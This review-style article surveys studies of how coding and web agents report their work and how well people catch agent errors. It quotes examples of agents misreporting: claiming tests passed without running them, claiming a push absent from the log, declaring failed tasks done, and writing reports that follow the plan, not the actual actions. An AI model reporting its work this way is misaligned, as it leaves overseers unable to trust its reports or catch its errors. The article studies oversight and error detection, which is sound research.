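Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, examined 5,851 sessions in which developers used coding agents on their own projects. They compared the plan the agent stated, the log of its tool calls and its last message to the developer. To make the three comparable, they translated each into a sequence of action types, drawn from a set of six that included reading, writing and executing.

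Their measure of omission is the share of logged actions that no claim in the report refers to:

omission = 1 − (logged actions matched by at least one claim) ÷ (all logged actions)

Mean omission was 0.906. In other words, a report referred to 9.4% of the actions in its session, or about one in eleven.

Recoverability is how much of the log a reader could rebuild from the report alone. A language model read each report and listed the types of action it implied, and the researchers compared the list with the log by means of an F1 score:

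F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of listed actions that appear in the log, and recall is the share of logged actions that appear in the list. The mean F1 score, which combines the two, was 0.20.

Both results mostly reflect how short the reports are, and people want reports to be short. The median session had 59 actions and the median report made four claims. Since each claim could match only one action, four claims could cover at most 7% of the 59 actions. A list of four correct actions would have a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.07, for an F1 of 0.13, and the median F1 in the study was 0.14. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich accept that some of the omission is inevitable.

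Reports were almost as complete when the work had gone badly as when it had gone well. The omission rate was only 1.6 percentage points higher in sessions where the developer later changed or removed lines the agent had written. Thin reports are normal, so reviewers cannot use them to identify sessions that went badly.

The third measure, the repair index, is positive when a report resembles the plan more than it resembles the work. It relies on the longest common subsequence (LCS), which is the longest series of action types that two sequences share in the same order, with gaps allowed:

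repair index = LCS(report, plan) ÷ length of report − LCS(report, log) ÷ length of report

Suppose an agent plans to read a file, edit it and run the tests. It reads two files, makes two edits and stops. It then reports that it edited the file and ran the tests. Both reported actions are in the plan (2 ÷ 2), but only the edit is in the log (1 ÷ 2), so the repair index is 0.5.

Among the 2,327 sessions that had all three records, the median index was exactly zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the index rose with divergence, which measures how far the agent departed from its plan:

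divergence = 1 − LCS(plan, log) ÷ length of plan

In the example, two of the three planned actions took place in order, so divergence is one third. Across the sessions, the rank correlation between divergence and the repair index was 0.55.

Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. If the log contains the entire plan in order, anything the report shares with the plan it also shares with the log, so the repair index cannot rise above zero. The more of the plan is missing from the log, the higher the index can go. The definitions don't require high values in those sessions, but where agents had departed furthest from their plans, the typical report did resemble the plan more than the work. A reviewer who remembers the plan will have trouble catching this error, because the report will match what they remember.

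The study covers only coding, and 83% of its sessions came from Claude Code. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for comparable data from graphical interfaces, but one collection they considered had the agents' actions but not their messages.

The study also cannot establish how often reports are false. The researchers used a language model to judge whether the log supported claims that simple matching could not settle. On a sample of 99 such claims, the model agreed poorly with hand coding (kappa 0.185), accepting 67% while the hand coder accepted 36%. The researchers draw no conclusions from its verdicts. Its matches also feed into the omission figure, so its leniency would make reports look more complete than they are. The repair index doesn't use the model's verdicts.

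The claims that the hand coder rejected show how reports go wrong. One agent reported that all tests passed after it had searched the test files without running any of them. Another reported that it had pushed its changes to the shared repository, but its log contained no push. The log showed the agent reading and editing files, and ended with a status check.

Other studies have found similar overstatement. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) classifies 235 of the unfaithful claims, or 69.3%, as overstated success. One agent merged some changes, passed 225 tests, pushed a branch and reported "Done". But it had created the branch in the main repository, and the pull request that needed the changes tracked a different branch in a contributor's copy, so the pull request did not receive them. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) analyses users' accounts of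 failures, 679 of which (10.3%) involve an agent that misreported its own actions. People seldom post about runs that went well, so this percentage does not show how often agents misreport.

Agents that work on websites and graphical interfaces make the same mistake. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) lists among their typical failures the assumption that a failed action succeeded. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports how often this happened, but only on websites that the researchers had altered to make the tasks harder. Four of the six agents that read pages as text declared nearly every altered run finished, but 54% to 85% of those runs had failed. In one of them, Gemini 3.1 Pro submitted a return for a purchase, received a forged success response and stopped without checking the order's status.

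### Reasoning text

If a final report leaves out too much, the agent's reasoning text might supply what is missing. A reviewer can rely on that text as an explanation only if it both matches and influenced what the agent did.

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Say One Thing, Do Another?*, tested whether phone agents' reasoning matches their actions. At each step, they took a reference action as correct and compared it with both the action the agent performed and the action its reasoning implied. In an execution gap, the reasoning implies the correct action but the agent performs a different one. In a reasoning gap, the agent performs the correct action but its reasoning implies a different one. Execution gaps were more common in 14 of 18 combinations of model and test set. Larger models had fewer gaps, but a model with 72 billion parameters still had execution gaps in more than 10% of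 steps.

*PACT* (Cai, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a phone agent whose actions sometimes contradicted its stated plans. In one run it wrote that it would tap a visible plus button, then issued a command to launch an app. In another it announced a downward swipe and swiped upwards. With ordinary training, the agent's action matched its stated plan in 83.7% of the steps that fixed rules could judge. Training aimed at this problem raised the figure to 89.7%. Another variant, which corrected wrong actions without checking whether the plan had been right, improved the agent's accuracy at locating things on the screen from 91.8% to 96.0% but made its plans a worse guide to its actions, which matched them in only 80.0% of steps.

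A reviewer can catch mismatches like these by comparing the reasoning with the log, but finding out whether the reasoning influenced the action takes an experiment. *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) describes the usual methods, which include planting a bias in the input and cutting short or corrupting the reasoning. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another. When about 90% of the borrowed reasoning was included, the model's preferred action followed it in 68.9% of 396 mismatched pairs. In *Agentic Critical Training* (2026), researchers inserted a plausible but wrong rationale into 400 decisions in a simulated household. The original model followed it in 81.75% of cases, and a model trained to judge actions critically followed it in 28.25%.

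So the reasoning text often affects the action. But these experiments also show models acting on reasoning that does not fit their situation, as an agent does when it misreads a screen. The reasoning can then correctly explain why the agent acted while misdescribing what was on the page. Reviewers may also see little of it. Only 11.5% of Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich's sessions contained any separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests that the developers' tools had stored summaries.

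### Linking each claim to the log

Several recent proposals would save a reviewer from having to find the evidence for a claim. *TRACER* (2026) attaches a record to every sentence of an answer. The record lists the tool result behind the sentence and whether the sentence quotes, condenses or draws an inference from that result.

In *LEDGER*, Kim, Miao and Liu (2026) turn a session into a graph in which a reviewer can follow links from a claim to the actions, files and checks behind it. They point out that a fully visible log can still be hard to audit, because someone has to work out which entries bear on which conclusion. A program copies the log entries from the transcript, but a language model groups them and draws the links. Kim and colleagues describe that structure as an interpretation and let reviewers open the original entries.

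*Actions with Receipts* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) addresses a different danger, that a genuine citation or log gets attached to the wrong claim. Its "receipt" uses hashes, short codes that change whenever the underlying data changes, to tie a claim to the exact passage that is supposed to support it, the version of the source and the preceding actions. The system detected 1,275 of 1,280 deliberate substitutions. However, the hashes cannot be used to determine whether the passage supports the claim. A simple check for shared words accepted all 16 misleading claims that the researchers had written to fool it, and a stricter check wrongly accepted about 7% in a larger test. The scheme also assumes that the software recording the run is trustworthy.

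Claims about actions are easier to link to the log than claims about outcomes. "I ran the tests" can link to a command, but "The bug is fixed" needs a link to a check of the fix. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that outcomes made up 32% of the claims in their study, and that the rejected ones often had no such check. They suggest that review tools mark any outcome claim that no action in the log checked.

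### One failed run in every medium

In a constructed example that combines these limits, a user asks an agent to turn off auto-renewal for a subscription. The agent opens the account page and clicks the switch, which slides to "off". The page also opens a confirmation dialog below the visible area, and the account keeps its old setting until someone presses "Confirm". The agent takes a screenshot, sees the switch at "off" and reports success without scrolling down.

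| Medium | What it contains | What a reviewer can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Screenshot after the click | The switch at "off" and no dialog | The page reacted to the click |
| Live view | The same part of the page that the agent saw | The same, unless the viewer scrolls down |
| Action log | One click at the point 912, 388, then a screenshot | The agent clicked once and never scrolled |
| Accessibility tree or page code | The switch and the open dialog, if the software saved the full text after the click | Someone still has to confirm the change |
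| Terminal output | Nothing, or the switch's position if the agent used a script | What the page displayed |
| Reasoning text | "The switch is off, so auto-renewal is disabled." | The agent relied on the position of the switch |
| Final report | "I have turned off auto-renewal." | The agent treated the task as finished |
| Account page after reloading | The switch at "on" and the next renewal date | The subscription will still renew |

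This is a silent error, which produces no visible warning and passes the checks on display. A careful reviewer who compares the final report with the screenshot and the reasoning will find that they agree, and will probably become more confident in a wrong conclusion. The reasoning would also pass tests of faithfulness, since it matches and explains the agent's behaviour. A link from the claim to its evidence would lead to the screenshot of the switch, which might prompt a suspicious reviewer to ask whether anything else supports the claim.

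On many sites a switch like this takes effect at once, and a successful run there would leave the same screenshot, log entries and final report. A reviewer could tell the two runs apart from those records only by already knowing that this site asks for confirmation and noticing that the log has no second click. Saved page code would also distinguish them, but only if the software kept all of it and the reviewer looked.

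Reloading works because the browser discards the current page and fetches the stored setting again. Some automatic verifiers do a similar check by reading the application state directly. The reloaded page shows that the task failed but not why, and reloading may also have closed the unconfirmed dialog. The reviewer then needs the log to learn that the agent clicked the switch and then stopped.

The check is also easy here because the user asked for one setting with one correct value. If the user had asked the agent to switch to the cheapest suitable plan, the reloaded page would show the account's current plan, but not whether the agent had overlooked a cheaper one.

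## Experiments on checking a finished web task

Even when a trace records an error, a reviewer can miss it, misread it or judge it against the wrong goal. Several experiments have measured how often people avoid all three mistakes when they check what an agent did on the web. Most of the tasks are questions with one correct answer, such as how much a family would save by buying annual museum passes. This makes the reviewers' verdicts easy to score, but the results are less informative about tasks in which an agent changes an account or submits a form.

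### Users who ran the agent themselves

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) describes three studies of Magentic-UI, a research prototype of a computer-use agent. The agent's trace shows the plan, a text description of each action, summaries of groups of actions, regular screenshots and a final answer. An icon beside an action opens the matching screenshot. Each study had twelve participants, all employees of a large technology firm who had some experience with agents.

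In the first study, participants ran three tasks at the same time, as people might when they delegate work and turn to something else. They could watch the browser live, take control of it and edit the agent's plan. Leaving out attempts that ran out of time or hit technical faults, the results were:

| Task | Finished attempts | Ended wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Add a Hawaiian pizza from a named restaurant to the cart | 9 | 1 |
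| Save every tuna appetiser on a recipe site to an alphabetised file | 10 | 5 |
| Work out what a family of four would save with annual aquarium passes | 12 | 10 |

In the one failed pizza order, the participant had also asked for garlic puffs and fries. The log listed three items as added to the cart, and the participant believed it, but the cart in the browser held only two. Magentic-UI's log describes actions in prose, so this entry was a claim about the outcome, which the participant could have disproved by looking at the cart.

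The errors in the aquarium task were harder to see. In six runs the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Three participants noticed, but none of them got the correct answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, whose residents pay a different price. Only two participants realised this, one because the agent raised the question and the other because they happened to be watching at the right moment.

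The high failure rate therefore reflects both errors that people missed and errors they noticed but could not fix. Some participants also had doubts but did not act on them. One said, "I'm just gonna trust it," after seeing that the agent was not using the aquarium's official website.

Participants sometimes disagreed with the researchers, and with each other, about what counted as a correct result. The aquarium's prices changed from day to day, and the three participants who noticed wanted different calculations: the average, the highest price or weekend prices only. One participant who received five of six tuna recipes called the list "probably good enough". The last factor in the detection formula depends on the reviewer having a definite goal to compare the outcome with, but these participants settled part of the goal only after seeing a result.

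### Flowcharts, citations and requirements

Participants in the first study found the trace long and repetitive. For the second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues made three kinds of summary, each linked to screenshots with the relevant parts highlighted:

- A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order.
- A cited summary explained the answer in prose, with links from its phrases to the evidence.
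- A specification listed the task's requirements, each ticked or unticked, and the assumptions the agent had made, such as that the family would bring no guests to the museum.

The researchers wrote the summaries by hand and kept the full trace available alongside. Participants imagined that they had set the task earlier and were returning to check the answer. They could answer "yes", "no" or "insufficient information to confirm". The counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

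| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Mean time on wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 9 of 23 (39%) | 11 of 12 (92%) | 427 s |
| Citations | 12 of 23 (52%) | 10 of 12 (83%) | 294 s |
| Specification | 15 of 23 (65%) | 12 of 12 (100%) | 542 s |

The specification did best, but the study was exploratory and used a different set of three tasks for each kind of summary, so the differences may come from the tasks. The scoring was also uneven, because the researchers accepted "insufficient information" as a correct judgement for both wrong answers in the citation tasks but for only one of the two in each of the other sets.

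Participants also spent the most time on the specification, so it fails the test of higher detection for the same reviewing time. They opened the original trace eight times when using the specification, compared with four times for the flowchart and twice for the citations. Some complained that the list took the evidence out of context. Having to go back to the trace may have helped them by making them do more of the checking themselves.

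On average, participants liked the full Magentic-UI trace least. But when the researchers asked eight of them which display would best help them check an answer, the full trace came first because of its detail.

### The controlled comparison

The interface in the third study combined the specification with the full trace. Clicking a requirement scrolled the trace to the supporting text and screenshot. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if its status was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. The comparison interface showed the trace and screenshots without these aids.

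Twelve new participants each judged eight answers, four with each interface. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could use a web browser freely and had about five minutes per task. This time they had to answer "yes" or "no" and rate their confidence from 1 to 7.

Accuracy was 72.9% with the plain trace and 77.1% with the new interface. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues do not list the underlying counts, but their results are detailed enough to reconstruct them. Each interface received 48 judgements, 24 of them on wrong answers. With the new interface 37 judgements were correct, and nobody rejected a right answer, so 24 of the 37 were right answers accepted and 13 were wrong answers caught. For the plain trace, the counts that fit are 13 wrong answers caught, 11 missed, 22 right answers accepted and 2 rejected. Weighting the average time for each kind of judgement by these counts gives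 exactly the reported overall averages:

plain trace: (13 × 270.79 + 11 × 251.85 + 22 × 208.39 + 2 × 151.31) ÷ 48 = 232.87 seconds

new interface: (13 × 229.63 + 11 × 234.48 + 24 × 210.71) ÷ 48 = 221.28 seconds

The same counts also reproduce the reported average confidence.

| | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| Wrong answers accepted | 11 of 24 | 11 of 24 |
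| Right answers accepted | 22 of 24 | 24 of 24 |
| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 4.17 | 4.60 |

The detection rate was 54% with both interfaces. The entire gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that people had rejected when using the plain trace. Those two people were close to guessing, since their confidence averaged 1.5 out of 7.

People who caught a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average rather than 271. The researchers report such differences as Hedges' g, which is the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of individual values, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. For time to catch an error, g was −0.65, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.54 to 0.12. A real reduction in time is plausible, but the interval includes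 zero. When the answer was right, people took about the same time with either interface.

The largest effect was on the confidence of people who accepted a wrong answer. They rated their confidence at 3.64 with the plain trace and 4.82 with the new interface (g = 0.85, interval 0.01 to 1.88).

| Mean confidence when people accepted | Plain trace | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| A right answer | 5.05 | 4.71 |
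| A wrong answer | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the plain trace, people were clearly less confident when they accepted a wrong answer than when they accepted a right one. That doubt was useful, because someone whose confidence is 3 out of 7 might check again before paying for anything. With the new interface, the difference disappeared. There were only 11 mistaken acceptances per interface, but the averages suggest a drawback that can't be seen from accuracy alone. *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), a study of silent defects in code, similarly found that confidence stayed about the same across tasks while the detection of defects varied.

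The green ticks may have contributed to the false confidence. The researchers had filled in the checklist from the agent's account, so if the agent wrongly reported that it had met a requirement, the interface showed a tick that looked like the result of an independent check. One participant said the tick made the system seem 100% confident.

The errors were also hard to see in any record of the agent's actions. When asked which members of Apple's board had not held top executive positions when they joined, the agent named one person and left out two. It was also asked for a film with the actress Isabelle Adjani that met several conditions, and it reported that none did, although *Nosferatu the Vampyre* qualified. A reviewer can check a listed item by following its link, but there is no link for a person or film the agent overlooked. One participant described "sort of trusting the model is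 doing this complete search" because there was no way to check.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

When participants in the second study accepted a wrong answer, they most often justified it by saying that the agent's process looked reasonable. One wrote that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". Participants in the controlled study, where the display made the process less prominent, still accepted wrong answers for this reason, but less often.

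A reasonable process is weak evidence of a correct answer because an agent usually follows one whether its answer is right or wrong. In the recipe task, for example, the agent generally went to the right website and saw the heading of the appetiser section, but did not scroll down to the recipes. A reviewer who read only the plan would have approved it without noticing this omission.

A reviewer can learn little about whether an agent's answer is right from seeing that its process looks reasonable. Suppose, as a made-up example, that half of the agent's answers are right, and that its process looks reasonable in 95% of the runs with right answers and 90% of the runs with wrong ones. After seeing a reasonable process, the reviewer should raise their estimate that the answer is right from 50% to only about 51% (0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.90)).

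An unreasonable process is more informative. With the same numbers, it would raise the chance that the answer is wrong from 50% to 67% (0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.05)). One participant, whose task was to find Yellowstone hikes recommended by people with children, caught an error this way after seeing that the agent's process did not include checking whether the reviewers had children. Reading the process is therefore worthwhile for finding missing steps, but the absence of an obvious gap is weak evidence that the answer is right.

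The mere presence of evidence could also reassure people. One participant accepted a wrong answer after seeing the kind of information they would have relied on themselves. In the controlled study, people often checked the parts that were easiest to verify, such as the arithmetic or whether a screenshot matched the text, and missed an error elsewhere. Checking the arithmetic would not reveal, for example, that the agent had started with the wrong ticket price.

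Research on other AI systems supports this account. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) asked people with a school-level background to judge a model's answers to science and mathematics problems from an engineering entrance exam. The problems were too hard for most participants to simply solve themselves, and half of the model's answers were wrong. Each of five groups of 25 participants saw a different kind of explanation with the answers. The last column below is calculated from the reported accuracy and the share of right answers accepted.

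| Shown with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 47% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 45% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 65% | 48% |
| An argument that the answer is right | 75% | 42% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 68% | 53% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that reasoning persuades people without informing them. Their figures support a slightly weaker claim, because the full reasoning led people to accept many more right answers and only a few more wrong ones, though it did not help them catch errors. The share of wrong answers that people rejected rose by more than about a point only when they saw the arguments for and against. That gain was only six points, and the groups were small.

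This may explain why participants in the Magentic-UI studies praised the list of assumptions. They could see from it where the agent could have chosen differently, and some found errors that way. A tick beside a requirement gives the reviewer no comparable reason to doubt the answer.

*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) examined flawed chains of reasoning and found that people's trust depended more on whether they agreed with the model's verdict than on whether the reasoning was sound. Leaving out a step of the reasoning barely affected their trust. In *Plan-Then-Execute*, He, Demartini and Gadiraju (2025) had 248 people use agents for simulated everyday tasks such as booking flights. They found that plausible-looking plans easily led people to trust an agent when they should not have.

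### Live pages restored to the agent's settings

Zhang and colleagues found that only about a quarter of an agent's steps are relevant to its answer. They then designed HANSEL, a tool that shows the relevant web pages instead of describing them. A language model selects the pages from the agent's trace. HANSEL then opens each one in a working browser view, repeats the agent's searches, filters and scrolling, and highlights the relevant parts in red.

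In one example, an agent had to find the cheapest student flat in Detroit but searched in Highland Park. HANSEL shows the property site with the student filter on, the results sorted by price and the wrong city in the search box. The reviewer can type in "Detroit" and see the correct result without redoing the rest of the search.

In a test on 96 runs, the selection missed 14% of the pages that human annotators had marked as evidence. The restored pages are also live, so a price or listing may have changed since the agent saw it.

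Fourteen participants each completed eight tasks, alternating between HANSEL and a chat-style display with the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the step-by-step trace, and participants could use other websites. The agent's answer was wrong in half of the tasks. Participants had to submit the correct answer, not just judge the agent's, so when the agent was wrong they had to find the error and fix it.

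| | Answer and source links | HANSEL |
|---|---|---|
| Correct submissions, all tasks | 42 of 56 (75.0%) | 46 of 56 (82.1%) |
| Correct submissions, agent right | 25 of 28 (89.3%) | 27 of 28 (96.4%) |
| Correct submissions, agent wrong | 17 of 28 (60.7%) | 19 of 28 (67.9%) |
| Mean time for correct submissions | 168 s | 130 s |
| Mean confidence (1 to 7) | 4.82 | 6.05 |

HANSEL saved participants a statistically significant amount of time, and the difference was about the same when the researchers included tasks that participants got wrong. Participants also reported less effort. They made four more correct submissions out of 56 with HANSEL, two of them on tasks where the agent was wrong, but this difference in accuracy was not significant (p = 0.29).

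Confidence rose by more than a point on the seven-point scale, which looks out of proportion to that gain. But Zhang and colleagues do not report confidence separately for right and wrong submissions, so it is unclear whether HANSEL produced false confidence, as the Magentic-UI checklist did. Worryingly, they do report that some participants mainly checked that the agent had taken the actions they expected, then accepted the answer without examining whether those actions were correct.

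### Why people did the task again

Recordings from the HANSEL study show how people checked answers without the restored pages. In 10 of the 42 tasks they got right with the ordinary display, participants went straight to a browser and did the task themselves. In others, they used the trace as instructions. One participant switched between the trace and a website, repeating the agent's filters and sort orders one at a time. Participants finished without leaving the display in only 2 of those 42 tasks, compared with 23 of the 46 they got right with HANSEL. These figures exclude tasks that ended in a wrong submission, where people may have checked less.

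*In Search of Verifiability*, a 2023 paper by Fok and Weld, offers a reason for this. It argues that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the answer. If an AI system answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights a sentence from a trusted source that gives his birthplace, the reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. But if it classifies a film review as positive and highlights a sentence of praise, the reader still has to read the rest of the review. When an explanation does not allow verification, a careful person has to solve the problem from scratch and saves no time.

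Many web tasks are more like the film review. A highlighted price shows what one flat costs, but not that the flat is the cheapest. To check that, the reviewer needs the whole list, correctly filtered and sorted by price. HANSEL provides such a list, which probably explains much of the time it saved. Reviewers had nothing comparable for the missing Isabelle Adjani film, because no single page could show that the agent had considered every candidate.

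Redoing the task also affects what these experiments measure. Many participants in the controlled Magentic-UI study redid it, and Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that this may have reduced the difference in results between the two interfaces. Someone who finds the answer independently doesn't need the trace, so its layout can hardly affect their verdict. The 54% detection rate may therefore partly reflect how well people can answer difficult web questions in five minutes.

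Several participants in that study said they would not make such an effort in everyday use, especially when little was at stake. In both studies, participants also knew that the researchers were watching, and checking was their only job. People would probably check less carefully in everyday use, so their detection rates are likely to be lower than in these experiments.

### A larger experiment with and without evidence

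In *PageGuide*, Nguyen, Bui and colleagues (2026) tested a browser extension that links each part of an agent's answer to highlighted evidence. For text, a click takes the reader to the relevant words on the page. For maps and images, the extension draws boxes or arrows on a screenshot. In multi-step tasks, it also attaches such evidence to the steps.

In their much larger experiment, 92 students each judged eight answers, four with the evidence and four without. Some questions were about a single crowded page, while others required several websites, for example to find out what a film character wore and add the clothes to a shopping cart.

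| | Without evidence | With evidence |
|---|---|---|
| All answers judged correctly | 65% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 60% | 70% |
| Right answers accepted | 71% | 86% |
| Mean time on wrong answers | 76 s | 77 s |
| Mean time on right answers | 82 s | 71 s |

The overall gain in accuracy was statistically significant. Detection rose by 10 points, false alarms fell from 29% to 14%, and people spent no more time on wrong answers. By the measure defined earlier, the evidence narrowed the gulf of evaluation.

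This does not contradict the smaller studies, because they made a different comparison. Nguyen and colleagues removed the highlights and references from their baseline, and in the multistep tasks they also removed the evidence for each step. With this baseline, 15% of participants said they could not confirm what the agent had done. One assumed that the third item in a shopping cart was the orange they had asked for, although they could not see it. The Magentic-UI baseline included every screenshot and the full text of the trace. Giving people evidence they lack seems to improve detection, but reorganising evidence they already have has not yet been shown to help.

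The reported times may be unreliable. Overall, people took an average of 73 seconds without the evidence and 67 with it, but in both conditions the separate averages for right and wrong answers are higher than the overall average, which is impossible if they cover the same judgements. The accuracy figures for right and wrong answers are consistent with the overall accuracy.

### How many judgements a study needs

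The same detection rate with two displays does not prove that they are equally good. The controlled Magentic-UI study had 24 wrong answers per interface, so the true rates could differ by up to about 28 percentage points in either direction.

A power calculation estimates how many judgements a study needs to have a good chance of finding a real difference. For two detection rates p₁ and p₂, with the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of success, the approximate number for each display is:

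n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Suppose a new display raised the share of wrong answers that people caught from 13 in 24 (about 54%) to 70%. Most companies would welcome that improvement, but a study would need about 143 judgements of wrong answers per display to find it reliably. If each participant judged two wrong answers per display, as in the Magentic-UI study, that would take 72 people. With only 24 judgements per display, the share caught would have to rise to about 88% for the study to have the same chance of finding the improvement.

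| Study | Judgements of wrong answers per display |
|---|---|
| Controlled Magentic-UI study | 24 |
| HANSEL study | 28 |
| Needed to find a rise from 54% to 70% | 143 |
| PageGuide study | about 184 |

The PageGuide figure assumes that right and wrong answers were equally common. Confirming a difference as small as the one in the HANSEL study, from 60.7% to 67.9%, would take about 700 judgements per display.

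The formula assumes that judgements are independent, but these were not. A careful person tends to do well on several tasks, and some errors are harder for everyone. Repeated judgements by the same people about the same few answers therefore carry less information than the same number of independent judgements. On the other hand, having each person use both displays removes some of the differences between people, so 143 is best treated as a rough guide to scale. The number of different tasks also matters, because a hundred people judging the same four errors would reveal little about any others.

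### The case for saving time

The designers of these tools cite saved effort as well as detection. People delegate tedious work to save effort, and Zhang and colleagues argue that a system that demands constant attention defeats that purpose. *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about studying traces during or after a long run. In its experiment, eight people looked up facts about what agents had done, such as how long a stage took or which files it produced. With a new display, they took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93% correctly instead of 80%. They did not have to judge whether the agents' work was right, so the study shows that a better layout can make a trace easier to read, but not that it helps people catch mistakes.

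A faster check is an improvement if reviewers still catch the same share of errors, and the time saved matters more as agents become more reliable. With the new Magentic-UI interface, people took 221 seconds per answer and caught 54% of the errors. At that rate, reviewing 100 answers from an agent that gets 90 of them right would take a little over six hours and catch between five and six errors, which is more than an hour of review per caught error. Few people would spend that long checking restaurant recommendations or recipes. A saving like HANSEL's, about 37 seconds per answer, would cut roughly an hour from the total.

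People may also do a quick check when they would otherwise do none. Participants who said they would never repeat a task in everyday life might still look at two highlighted pages. The experiments could not measure this benefit because they required everyone to review every answer.

The main objection is the rise in confidence. People decide whether to check again partly by how sure they feel, and with the Magentic-UI checklist, participants felt as sure about the wrong answers they accepted as about the right ones. Someone who saves 40 seconds on a check and then doesn't check again before making a payment may lose far more than they gained. To find out how often that happens, an experiment would have to let participants choose when to stop checking and penalize them for the errors they accept.

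## Experiments on checking work done in code and the terminal

A computer-use agent that works through commands and scripts leaves its reviewer mostly text. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) found that command-line agents did about as well as agents that operate the screen, or better, on documents, video editing, computer-aided design and other work whose result is a structured file. Text has some clear advantages over a screenshot, since it is exact and searchable, and a reviewer who has the code can often run it again. Even so, programmers miss many errors in short pieces of code that they are free to test.

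### Silent and visible defects

In the controlled experiment in *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people with at least basic Python used a coding agent to write six short functions each, for jobs such as merging class timetables and totalling members' bills. The researchers decided in advance what the agent would produce:

| Kind of task | Agent's code | Displayed checks |
|---|---|---|
| No defect | Correct | Pass |
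| Silent defect | Wrong | Pass |
| Blatant defect | Wrong | Fail, with a comment that points out the problem |

Participants did one task of each kind in each of two rounds. They could reread the requirements, edit the code, run it on their own inputs and question the agent. The work had to pass the checks before they could hand it over, but the researchers told them the checks covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code.

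Participants found and fixed the silent defect in 28 of 71 tasks (39%). In 34 of the 43 tasks where they failed (79%), they still rated their confidence in the solution at 4 or 5 out of 5. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues saw the same false confidence in people who checked web tasks. Average confidence in the first round was 4.30 when participants fixed the defect and 4.12 when they didn't, a difference too small to be a useful warning.

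The researchers distinguish three meanings of oversight. Perceived oversight is how carefully and successfully people think they have checked. Behavioural oversight is what they visibly do, such as reading the code or running a test. Effective oversight is whether they find and fix the defect. Behavioural oversight was almost universal, with participants doing some checking beyond the compulsory checks in 65 of the 71 tasks, but effective oversight was less common. A company that records whether its reviewers opened a file or ran a test would measure only behavioural oversight.

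People's ratings of their own thoroughness were more informative than their confidence, but only when compared with the same person's other ratings. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough on the one they resolved. People who generally gave themselves high ratings did not check more than others.

Tasks with a resolved defect took 10.8 minutes on average, compared with 5.8 minutes for the rest. Some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code, so the gap doesn't show that slower checking finds more defects. The task in which people resolved the most silent defects also had the shortest average time, 6.1 minutes.

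### The billing task

That task was to total each member's charges. An approved charge adds to the total, a refund reduces it, and a cancelled charge has no effect. The agent's code treated refunds as cancellations and ignored them. With made-up amounts, three possible tests give these results:

| Test input for one member | Correct total | Total from the agent's code |
|---|---|---|
| An approved charge of 50 | 50 | 50 |
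| An approved charge of 50 and a cancelled charge of 20 | 50 | 50 |
| An approved charge of 50 and a refund of 50 | 0 | 50 |

Only the test with the refund exposes the defect. The test with the cancelled charge looks just as careful because it covers a special case from the requirements. But correct and defective code produce the same result on it, so passing it is no evidence that the code handles refunds correctly.

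Nine of the 12 people who received this defect resolved it. The researchers explain that a participant could miss it by rerunning the supplied example, or by asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for. In interviews, participants described relying on such checks across the tasks. One ran the test cases and the displayed checks, and said that when both passed, "I assumed the solution was correct." Another copied the instructions to the agent and asked it to handle the edge cases. Neither had to think about refunds in particular. To write the test that reveals the defect, a person has to suspect that the code might mishandle refunds, then work out the right total independently of what the program prints.

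The other defects were harder to find:

| Task | Silent defect | Input that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping classes in a room | Also merges back-to-back classes | One class that starts exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Drops members from their second class | One member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's current status | Keeps the first reading listed | Two readings, with the newer one listed second | 4 of 12 |
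| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request | An earlier request that appears later in the list | 5 of 11 |
| Merge tags that differ only in capitals | Separates them again when sorting | "HIIT" and "hiit" | 6 of 12 |
| Total members' bills | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

The timetable defect was one wrong comparison, "less than or equal to" instead of "less than". Although it was visible in a short function, 11 of 12 people handed over the code with the defect still in it. Seeing the exact code did little to help people who didn't know which character to check. Most people expect a refund to lower a bill, but fewer probably have any expectation about how a timetable should show two classes when one starts as the other ends, and a timetable that merges them looks reasonable.

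### Where the checking failed

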